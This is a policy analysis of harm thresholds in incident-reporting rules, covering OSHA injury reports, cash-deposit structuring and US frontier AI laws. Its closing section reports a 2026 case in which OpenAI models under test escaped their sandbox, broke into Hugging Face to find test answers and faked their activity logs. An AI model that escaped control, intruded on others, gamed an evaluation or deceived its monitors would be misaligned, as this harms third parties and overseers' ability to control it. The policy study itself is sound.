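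The new reports also revealed a hazard spread over many employers. OSHA's Atlanta office noticed that supermarket and restaurant workers kept losing fingertips to food slicers, and it sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations. A slicer almost never puts three people in hospital at once, so these injuries would almost never have met the old threshold, however common they became.

### The reports that never came

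Michaels estimated, partly from workers' compensation claims, that employers were failing to report "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries. Many small firms did not know about the rule. Others knew but thought that not reporting would cost them little, since the basic penalty was then $1,000.

Later checks support his estimate. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018) cites a Massachusetts analysis of 120 of the most serious amputations in compensation records, of which employers had reported 38. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) matched employers' reports in Michigan with hospital records by name, date and injury. Employers had failed to report 1,627 (56%) of the 2,887 reportable hospitalisations from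 2016 to 2018. Compliance rose from 42% to 45% over the three years, an increase that could be due to chance.

The missing cases also distort comparisons between industries and between firms of different sizes. Employers reported 65% of the hospitalisations in manufacturing but 8% of those in farming, forestry and fishing. Firms with at least 250 employees reported 68% of theirs, compared with 33% for firms with ten or fewer. An agency that sent inspectors wherever it received the most reports would therefore visit too many large factories and too few farms.

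Both lists can miss the same injury. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, in *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance*, estimated how often this happened with amputations, using a method called capture-recapture. Hospitals had recorded 1,153 amputations, and employers had reported 362 of these, or 31%. If employers also reported 31% of the cases that hospitals missed, their 575 reports imply a true total of

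575 × 1,153 ÷ 362 ≈ 1,831.

The two lists together contain 1,366 cases, which leaves about 465 on neither. The study's more elaborate model gives the same figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 370 to 561. The simple calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. If conspicuous injuries tend to appear on both lists, the true total is higher.

Lowering the threshold exposed thousands of injuries but did not make employers report all of them. When a single injury must be reported, no employer with a qualifying injury is below the threshold, so the remaining gap comes from employers who don't know the rule, dispute whether an injury qualifies, or choose not to report. Inspections suggest that the gap matters, because at 246 of the 465 Michigan workplaces that inspectors visited after a hospitalisation, the employer had still not corrected the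 hazard that caused it.

### Splitting cash deposits

American banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The threshold doesn't measure harm, but the rule is a useful comparison because customers know the number and can choose the size of each deposit. Someone with $27,000 who wants to avoid a report might make three deposits of $9,000.

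Banking law catches some of this with a grouping rule called aggregation. A bank must add up the cash transactions it knows were made by or for one person in one business day, across all its branches, with deposits and withdrawals totalled separately. Three $9,000 deposits at three branches on Monday lead to a report if the bank knows they belong together. They would not lead to a report if they were spread over three business days or made at three unrelated banks.

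Congress dealt with these gaps in 1986 by making splitting, or "structuring", a crime in itself (31 USC 5324). The offence depends on purpose. A shopkeeper can legally deposit $9,000 every evening if that is what the till holds, but holding back $2,000 to avoid a report is a crime, even if all the money came from lawful sales. In 1994 the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the customer knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement later the same year. Banks must also report suspected structuring once the transactions add up to $5,000.

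It is hard to measure how well the grouping rule works, because a deposit that escapes it leaves no cash report. In some places, FinCEN has collected reports of smaller transactions. PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* describes an order that required certain money-service businesses near the south-western border to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 between 7 March and 2 September 2026. An earlier order set the lower limit at $200, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. Such reports can show what happens below the national threshold, although customers who learn of the order can start keeping their transactions under $1,000 instead.

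The $10,000 threshold was unchanged as of July 2026. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML* (Roland, 2026) reports that FinCEN's director said Treasury officials might raise it, but had not included this in a related rule proposal. Anthony, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the government has never adjusted the figure for inflation. Matching its original purchasing power would now take roughly $80,000. Inflation therefore makes banks report more and more ordinary transactions, although no one decided that they should.

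The cash rule has an advantage over most disclosure laws because the customer has a reason to split the money, but the bank does the counting and faces penalties if it fails to report. An AI developer that must report its own incidents decides which injuries count as one incident and also benefits from a low count. A ban on structuring for AI would have to cover how developers divide and describe injuries afterwards, since they don't choose how many people a faulty model injures in the way that a customer chooses the size of a deposit.

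### Looking for a bunch below the line

If people avoid a threshold, their transactions should pile up just below it and thin out just above it. Analysts call this bunching. They measure it by fitting a smooth curve to the number of transactions at amounts further from the threshold, then using the curve to predict how many would fall near the threshold if nobody were avoiding it. In this invented example from one bank, the curve falls by 12% from each band to the next.

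| Cash deposit | Predicted by the curve | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| $7,001 to $8,000 | 500 | 500 |
| $8,001 to $9,000 | 440 | 440 |
| $9,001 to $10,000 | 387 | 620 |
| $10,001 to $11,000 | 341 | 210 |
| $11,001 to $12,000 | 300 | 300 |

The bank has 233 more deposits than expected just below the threshold and 131 fewer than expected just above it. The two numbers don't have to match, because a customer can split one deposit of $19,000 into two of $9,500.

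A density test checks whether chance could explain such a break. The standard version, which the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008, estimates the density of observations just on each side of the line and compares the logarithms of the two densities. The counts in the bands can be used to approximate this test roughly. The observed gap is ln(210 ÷ 620) = −1.08, while the curve predicts ln(341 ÷ 387) = −0.13. The difference is about 0.95, with a standard error of roughly √(1/210 + 1/620) = 0.08, so the break is about twelve standard errors wide and almost certainly not due to chance.

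That result would not prove that anyone broke the law. People like round numbers, and a deposit of exactly $10,000 does not have to be reported because the rule covers only larger ones. An analyst should check whether deposits also bunch at $8,000 or $12,000, where there is no threshold. Some customers may also have an innocent reason to stay below $10,000, such as an insurance policy that covers cash only up to that amount.

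The test also needs many observations on both sides of the threshold. Regulators often lack data from below it, since companies must report only incidents that exceed it. There are probably too few AI incidents as well. Suppose a regulator learned of four incidents with 46 to 50 people injured and one with 51 to 55. If each were equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, at least four of the five would fall below it 19% of the time by chance. Bunching also reveals only events that end up near the threshold. The test would not detect a company that divides 120 injuries into forty incidents of three, or a Michigan farm that never reports its injuries to OSHA.

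### Four routes to a low count

Splitting works whenever the law doesn't define what counts as one incident. A developer could treat each hospital, each day or each version of a model as a separate incident. A grouping rule narrows the choice. The EU's rules for financial firms, for example, group recurring incidents by root cause. Developers can then exploit the limits of the grouping rule, as cash customers do when they spread deposits over several days or banks.

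A company can also choose a narrow category, as the Dallas managers did when they blamed air-traffic errors on pilots. OSHA's rule covers workers whom a hospital formally admits for treatment but not those it keeps only for observation or tests, so the wording of a hospital record can determine whether a report is due. Injuries can also be mislabelled without any bad intent. A review of compensation claims in Washington State looked at cases where a worker lost part of a limb or digit, and found that in more than two thirds of them the doctor's first report did not call the injury an amputation. Many reports recorded a cut or a fracture instead. OSHA had proposed to count only amputations with loss of bone, but dropped that condition after researchers warned that bone loss would be hard to establish at first.

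Delay lowers the count until the report is filed or corrected, and some health organisations left placeholder breach counts uncorrected for years. Late reports can also arrive after the evidence has changed. One building contractor waited three days to report a worker's fall through a roof, and in the meantime bought the missing safety equipment and coached other workers to say they had always had it. Penalties were too rare to discourage late reporting. The inspector general examined 21 cases that employers had reported 2 to 47 days after the incident, and found 17 in which OSHA should have imposed a penalty but had not.

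A company that does not look for harm may never reach the threshold. OSHA's deadline runs from when the employer or its agent learns of the injury. The agency had proposed to start the clock when any employee knew, but employers objected that the injured worker might be the only one who did. The final rule is fairer to employers but gives them less reason to ask about injuries. Michigan could find the missing cases only because its hospitals report separately. An AI regulator would similarly need information from hospitals, insurers or users that does not pass through the developer.

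Regulators can overlook harm too. Employers reported a few eye losses to OSHA from 2015 to 2021, but OSHA's *Severe Injury Report* for those years states that they reported none. OSHA had left such reports out of its data unless the worker was also admitted to hospital. After a review in 2024, it added the missing reports from 2016 onwards.

OSHA's time window can keep the number of reports low even when employers do nothing to avoid reporting. Employers must report a hospitalisation only if it begins within 24 hours of the incident, a limit OSHA chose to concentrate on emergencies. In the Washington data, 36% of work-related hospitalisations met that condition and nearly half came more than a month later, mostly for conditions that doctors classed as diseases. The window also excluded most COVID-19 cases, because symptoms took days to appear.

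### What a threshold is good for

With a fixed number, companies know in advance what they must report, and two companies with the same facts should reach the same answer. Vaguer duties can lead to too many reports as well as too few. Even under OSHA's fairly precise rule, about one in six reports from Michigan employers (257 cases) did not qualify, including heart attacks and visits to emergency departments. But with a fixed number, anyone who wants to avoid reporting also knows exactly where the threshold is and can stay below it.

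Thresholds also save money, though the savings are easy to overstate. Orrick (2026) reports that House Republicans who want higher thresholds for cash and suspicious activity reports cite an estimate that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act costs the financial sector $59 billion a year. That figure covers all controls against money laundering, so raising one threshold would save only part of it. OSHA estimated that its new reporting duty would take about 30 minutes per report.

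The more serious defence is that too many minor reports may distract a regulator from grave ones. Employers' groups predicted that the 2015 rule would overwhelm OSHA, and one warned of 210,000 calls a year. OSHA itself expected up to 117,000 reports if everyone complied, and about 25,000 when it extrapolated from six states that already required reports of single hospitalisations. In 2015 it received 10,388 reports from employers of about half of American workers, equivalent to around 20,000 nationally. The predicted overload did not happen because poor compliance kept the workload manageable.

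OSHA coped by inspecting about a third of the cases and asking most other employers to investigate themselves. But in 37 of the 63 employer investigations that the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General sampled, OSHA had no evidence that the employer had corrected the hazard. The agency did not need to raise the reporting threshold to protect its inspectors' time, because its guidelines set a separate threshold for inspections, which are compulsory after a death or when at least two workers go to hospital. If the inspection threshold turns out to be wrong, OSHA can change it and return to reports it already holds.

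## Frontier AI laws in the United States: more than fifty people or a billion dollars

OSHA missed almost every serious workplace accident when its reporting threshold was three hospitalized workers. American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models, set the threshold at more than fifty people dead or seriously injured. California enacted the first of these laws in 2025. New York and Illinois have since borrowed much of its wording, as has a leading bill in Congress.

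### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage above $1 billion.

The harm must also arise from a "single incident" in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

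Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries should be enough. The Act does not define "serious injury", although aviation law defines it in detail. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

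The three routes probably exclude more harm than the numeric threshold does. Faulty dosing advice that injured 120 patients, or a thousand, would not meet the definition even if everyone agreed that it was one incident, because bad medical advice is not a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control, and it would hardly amount to assault. A cyberattack can also fall outside the definition if a criminal directs the model closely enough to count as meaningful human oversight.

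### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and the fifty-person threshold governs only one of the four kinds.

| Critical safety incident | Harm needed before a report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out | One death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
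| Loss of control of a model | One death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. "Bodily injury" is a lower standard than "serious injury", so a bruise might be enough for the two triggers that use the lower standard.

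For stolen weights, even this low threshold depends on information that the developer may never get. If thieves copy a model in January and use it secretly until it causes a death in November, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only in November, and the developer may not hear of the death or connect it with the theft. If the thieves instead use the model to take $200 million from banks, the developer has nothing to report, because nobody is hurt and the loss is below $1 billion.

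The deception trigger is the only one that requires no harm. The numeric threshold still matters, because the deception must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe as the Act defines it. A model that lies about finishing a minor coding task probably does not qualify. The developer itself decides whether a deception qualifies, much as a hospital decides whether there is a low probability that its data was compromised.

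Developers do not have to report deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A duty to report every case that safety testers provoke would discourage testing. But if a model deceives its developer during an ordinary test of its programming ability, the developer may still have to report it.

### Deadlines and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

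The 24-hour duty applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred. Except in cases of deception, someone must already have been hurt or property damage must have exceeded $1 billion. A developer that discovers a theft of model weights and fears an attack the next day has no duty under the Act to warn anyone.

The state's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The form does not have to cover how many people were harmed. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to, so an early, low estimate could stay on file, as many placeholder figures for health data breaches have.

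Every frontier developer must report, but the Act sets penalties only for large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

No public evidence yet shows how often any of the four triggers applies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. The Office must review developers' reports, and it may also review incident reports submitted by the public.

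The definition of catastrophic risk matters more elsewhere in the Act, where it determines which dangers a large developer must cover in its published safety framework, in the risk assessments it summarises when it releases a model, and in the summaries it sends the state, normally every three months, about models it uses internally. A high threshold makes sense for those purposes because it directs planning towards disasters. It is less useful for triggering incident reports, since the authorities would probably hear of fifty deaths anyway, although without a report they might not learn that an AI model had contributed.

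### Where the numbers came from

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered "critical harms", which included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model acting with limited oversight. It did not define mass casualties, by headcount or otherwise. A developer would have had 72 hours to report an event, such as a theft of model weights, that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no critical harm had occurred.

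Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over the bill.

Early drafts of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The enacted version lowered the number of people to 50 and kept the $1 billion figure. In the invented medical chatbot example, where a few incidents cause much of the harm, this change would raise the number of reports from 40 to 91 a year and the share of harm they cover from 40% to 46%.

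A late change narrowed the trigger for stolen weights. The final text requires a death or bodily injury, so property damage alone is no longer enough. The wider wording, which includes property damage, remains in the Act's chapter on whistleblowers, where it only helps determine which employees the law protects.

The Act gives no reason for either number. In its 16 findings, the legislature argues that timely reports help the government respond to emerging dangers, but doesn't explain why the threshold is 50 people rather than 10 or 500, or how a billion dollars compares with 50 lives. Legislators may have chosen round numbers because they were easy to agree on.

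The Act also does not provide for a review of the harm threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but these definitions only determine which models and developers the Act covers. If fifty people proves too high a threshold, the legislature can change it, but no agency is responsible for advising it to do so.

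### New York and Illinois

When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the threshold was 100 or more people dead or seriously injured. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The largest difference for incident reporting is the deadline, which is 72 hours under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), effective 1 January 2027, and 15 days in California. Both laws require developers to report imminent danger within 24 hours.

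New York also defines the start of its reporting period more precisely than California does. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that knows of 48 confirmed serious injuries and 10 probable ones may already have a reasonable belief that the total exceeds 50. If so, the 72 hours have started even if hospitals have not confirmed every injury. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for dispute. Neither law's wording requires a developer to look for injuries it has not heard about.

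California and New York can both let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule. California can accept a federal rule even if the state would receive no reports under it, while New York requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports. From 2028, New York's office must publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the law, such as a different harm threshold.

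Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, developers must report critical safety incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk has the same exclusions as California's and New York's.

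Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The duty to publish a safety framework follows a year later. Incident reporting appears to start on the earlier date. If so, the number of states with a reporting duty in force will rise from one to three that day.

The audits could help detect undercounting. At the Dallas radar facility, outsiders with access to recordings found errors that managers had misclassified. An auditor inside an AI company could similarly check whether staff had split a serious event into several small ones or mislabeled a loss of control. The auditor would still see only the company's own evidence, which may not include what happened to the people harmed.

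### The FRONTIER Act

Congress had not enacted any of the federal bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. Any it does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The federal wording has changed several times. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observed that a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident. The draft also required developers to report critical safety incidents even if no one had been harmed, but it did not count deception by a model as such an incident.

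In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned part of that draft into a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restored the single-incident requirement and the deception trigger. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's and uses the same thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. One of its three routes is wider than California's because it includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. A model that helps a human hacker could therefore qualify even if the human stays in charge throughout.

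The bill differs from state law mainly in that it would require developers to report unauthorised access to weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. California requires them to report stolen weights only if someone is injured. The difference matters for events such as the 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold. Under the bill, developers would have 72 hours to report.

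Three of the four triggers require no harm, so the numeric threshold matters more for the government's stronger powers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and breaking one could cost $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary could act before fifty-one casualties had occurred, but would have to find a present or impending risk of harm on that scale from a single incident. A model that seriously injured two people a day in unrelated incidents would not qualify, however long this went on.

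The summary describes the threshold as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, which would include exactly 50, but the bill requires more than 50. The difference matters when companies check a number against the legal text, as does the difference between 500 and 501 people in the health data rules.

The bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the coverage thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The official could not change the harm threshold.

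The July bill went to committee on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The revised version may change the July definitions. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, a provision its sponsors aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised version would not override stronger state laws and that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

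### A federal bill without a number

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has no harm threshold. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. It would give developers seven days to report once they know or reasonably believe that a listed activity has occurred. The list includes attempts by models to evade oversight or resist shutdown, attempted thefts of model weights that had a credible prospect of success, and capabilities that could materially help people attack important software or build weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the bill covers.

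Moran's bill also exempts less testing than California does. Behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit is exempt only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not suggest that it would act similarly in real use. A developer would therefore have to report a test result that shows how a released model is likely to behave.

The bill is unusual in requiring reports of near misses. A developer must report if one of the listed harms was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided only because of circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards. Suppose a model helps someone plan an attack on a power grid. The provision applies if the attacker gives up because his laptop breaks, but not if the developer's filter blocks the last step. European aviation scores similarly distinguish luck from working safeguards.

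Developers would get some protection for reporting. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and governments could not use the information in it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. The government could still act on the information to prevent a danger. Pilots who report to NASA have similar protection, but NASA does not regulate airlines, whereas the Commerce Department would enforce the reporting duty. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

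Without a numeric threshold, the bill leaves unclear how to count repeated behavior. An AI agent might try to get around a permission setting thousands of times a day across its users, and the Commerce Department would have to decide by regulation whether this is one reportable activity or thousands. The bill also does little for the patients in the dosing example, because its categories concern control, security and dangerous capabilities. Ordinary medical harm would become reportable only if the Department added it by regulation as a serious harm to public safety.

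### Bills that act before release

The other two bills focus on the period before a model's public release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that the act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Department block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months.

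Hashim and colleagues give no harm threshold for either bill, and the powers they describe would not depend on one, because a regulator that can refuse to license a model can act before the model harms anyone. The regulator would still need incident reports to check whether its approvals were sound, and any duty to report would again need a definition of an incident.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to break into hospital networks and leaves it unsupervised for days, and the agent disables medical equipment. This is a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so it fits one of California's three routes, but the property damage is far below $1 billion.

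| Harm | California's fifty-person trigger | California's loss-of-control trigger, if control was lost | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 deaths | No report | Report | Report |
| 51 serious injuries | Report | Report | Report |
| Ten linked attacks, six serious injuries in each | Report only if they are a single incident | Report | Report |

In California, whether the developer must report the 49 deaths depends on whether anyone lost control of the agent. If someone did, even one death must be reported. The Act does not define "loss of control", and the developer could argue that none occurred because the agent did what the customer wanted. If that argument succeeds, the developer does not have to report any of the deaths.

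It is more natural to read the Act as requiring the harm itself to pass the threshold. But a regulator might also argue that a catastrophic risk materialises when the kind of attack that could kill more than fifty people takes place, even if fewer die, and the wording leaves some room for this. The Act sets no limit on how long after an attack a death can count, unlike aviation's 30-day rule. If two more patients die of their injuries after three months, bringing the total to 51, the attack becomes reportable, provided the developer is still following the patients.

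Because the threshold counts people without weighing severity, 51 serious injuries require a report even if all of them are broken arms, while 49 deaths do not. A trigger weighted by severity could avoid this result. If a hospital decides that one of the 51 injuries was minor, the incident no longer qualifies, because the threshold is more than 50.

The ten attacks seriously injure sixty people in total, and the outcome depends on whether they are a "single incident", which the Act does not define. There is a good case for treating them as one incident if the same agent carried them out on the same instruction and exploited the same flaw. Courts must also interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to warn the government of emerging dangers.

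A developer could reply that "single" must exclude something, and that ten attacks on ten hospitals on different days are ten incidents. It could add that the legislature knew how to write a broader rule, because SB 1047 referred to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". California's text has no rule for grouping events that would settle the dispute, and the developer is the first to decide whether to report.

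The July FRONTIER Act has the same ambiguity in its fifty-person trigger, but if control was lost, the developer would have to report before anyone was injured. The June draft did not limit the count to a single incident, so the sixty injuries could be added together. But a developer might then also have to count every serious injury linked to a model over its whole life, and a widely used model could eventually pass fifty through unrelated accidents. A rule that grouped events with a common cause within a fixed period would avoid both problems.

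## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: an incident below the threshold

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI had set them, and no human told them to attack another company. California's frontier AI law had been in force since January, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

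### Dates and models

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026). The date of the June alert comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the dates the attack started and ended come from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
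|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents (running copies of a model) using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, then resumes testing |
| 9 July | First attacker action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems |
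| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face recovered attacker actions spanning about four and a half days, but says the agents were inside its infrastructure for only about two and a half days. OpenAI's timeline probably explains the difference. It puts the agents on another company's service on 9 July and dates their first commands on Hugging Face's servers to 11 July.

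The number of models involved took longer to establish. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) blamed "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the company had mentioned two models, which left open whether there were more. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited Bloomberg's count of three.

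OpenAI's August account attributes most of the attack to the unreleased model, which was an internal research prototype, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports two models, but describes another internal model that obtained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. On current evidence, two models attacked Hugging Face, but the total could be higher if the incident includes what happened inside OpenAI.

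The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

### Why California's definition did not apply

All four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law resemble some part of these events, or what might easily have followed from them.

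| Kind of incident | Closest match in the breach | Obstacle to a duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Agents took credentials, data and code | No death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | A cyberattack that no human directed | No reported casualties or loss near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model | Agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and attacked another company | No death or bodily injury |
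| Deception that subverts the developer's controls | Agents faked parts of their activity logs | The evaluation setting, and doubt about whether catastrophic risk had materially increased |

The breach fits two of the law's three routes to catastrophe, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model that evades control, but it caused too little harm to be covered. Under the loss-of-control trigger, an injury to one person would have required a report, but hacking alone would not have, even if it had affected a hundred companies.

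The argument that the deception trigger did not apply is weaker. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure whether models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would fake their logs. Agents had also first reached the internet during training, before this evaluation.

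A regulator could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply. It would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to get test answers. But models that hide their activity while breaking into a real company seem more dangerous than models that do neither, whatever their goal.

California's law could apply to the unreleased model because it also covers models that a developer uses only internally. The EU's reporting duty starts when a developer places a model on the market, so it may not have covered the research prototype. OpenAI notified EU authorities anyway, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

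### How officials read the law

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That limit is reasonable for incidents in which criminals break into an AI company's email, but it fits this one poorly because the intruders were the AI company's own models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the breach mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A law that sorts incidents by type has to allow for reclassification, because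 the first report may come from a security team that has not yet investigated why a model acted as it did.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The breach cannot settle that question, because if a developer has no duty to report, its silence doesn't show whether it is complying.

Other American laws did not clearly require disclosure either. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, and that every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. No general rule requires developers to disclose dangerous AI behaviour they discover in testing if it has not yet caused concrete harm.

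### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, the current law, and SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

The text gives him a good argument, because SB 1047 required developers to report incidents even if no harm had occurred. An incident had to fit one of several categories, and two of them describe the breach well: a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

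The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", which meant a disaster such as mass casualties. OpenAI could have argued that a search for test answers on Hugging Face made no such disaster more likely. Wiener could answer that the failure of OpenAI's controls raised the risk because nothing guaranteed that the next target would be as harmless. His reading is the more natural one, but a court might not have shared it.

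SB 1047 would also have changed little about the July disclosure. If the bill's 72-hour clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion, it would have expired on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public on 21 July. SB 53 would have given OpenAI until 4 August if the breach had qualified.

A report on the unauthorised internet access in late May would have mattered more. If that access had been reportable, even a 15-day deadline would have expired by mid-June, about a month before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the access probably did not meet SB 1047's test, since it had not yet led to an attack on anyone.

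It is also unclear what the state would have done with such a report. A reporting duty might have helped most inside OpenAI. The company writes that the leaders handling the July outage did not know the significance of what a team had seen in May. Someone legally required to decide whether the May events were reportable would have had a reason to ask what they meant.

### Proposals to change the trigger

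The breach injured nobody, so lowering the fifty-person threshold, even to one person, would not have made it reportable. To cover such events, a law would have to count another kind of harm or drop the harm requirement.

| Proposal | Lower number? | Different kind of harm? | Report without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | No | Yes, intrusion into another party's confidential information | Yes, for conduct that could lead to such an intrusion |
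| GovAI, September 2026 | No | No new category | Yes, for near misses |
| White House task force, October 2026 | Uses no number | Any incident that involves a developer's models | Apparently, but this depends on what counts as an incident |
| Carnegie, November 2026 | Left open | Left open, beyond "serious incidents" | Left open |
| California, November 2026 | Left open | Left open | Left open |

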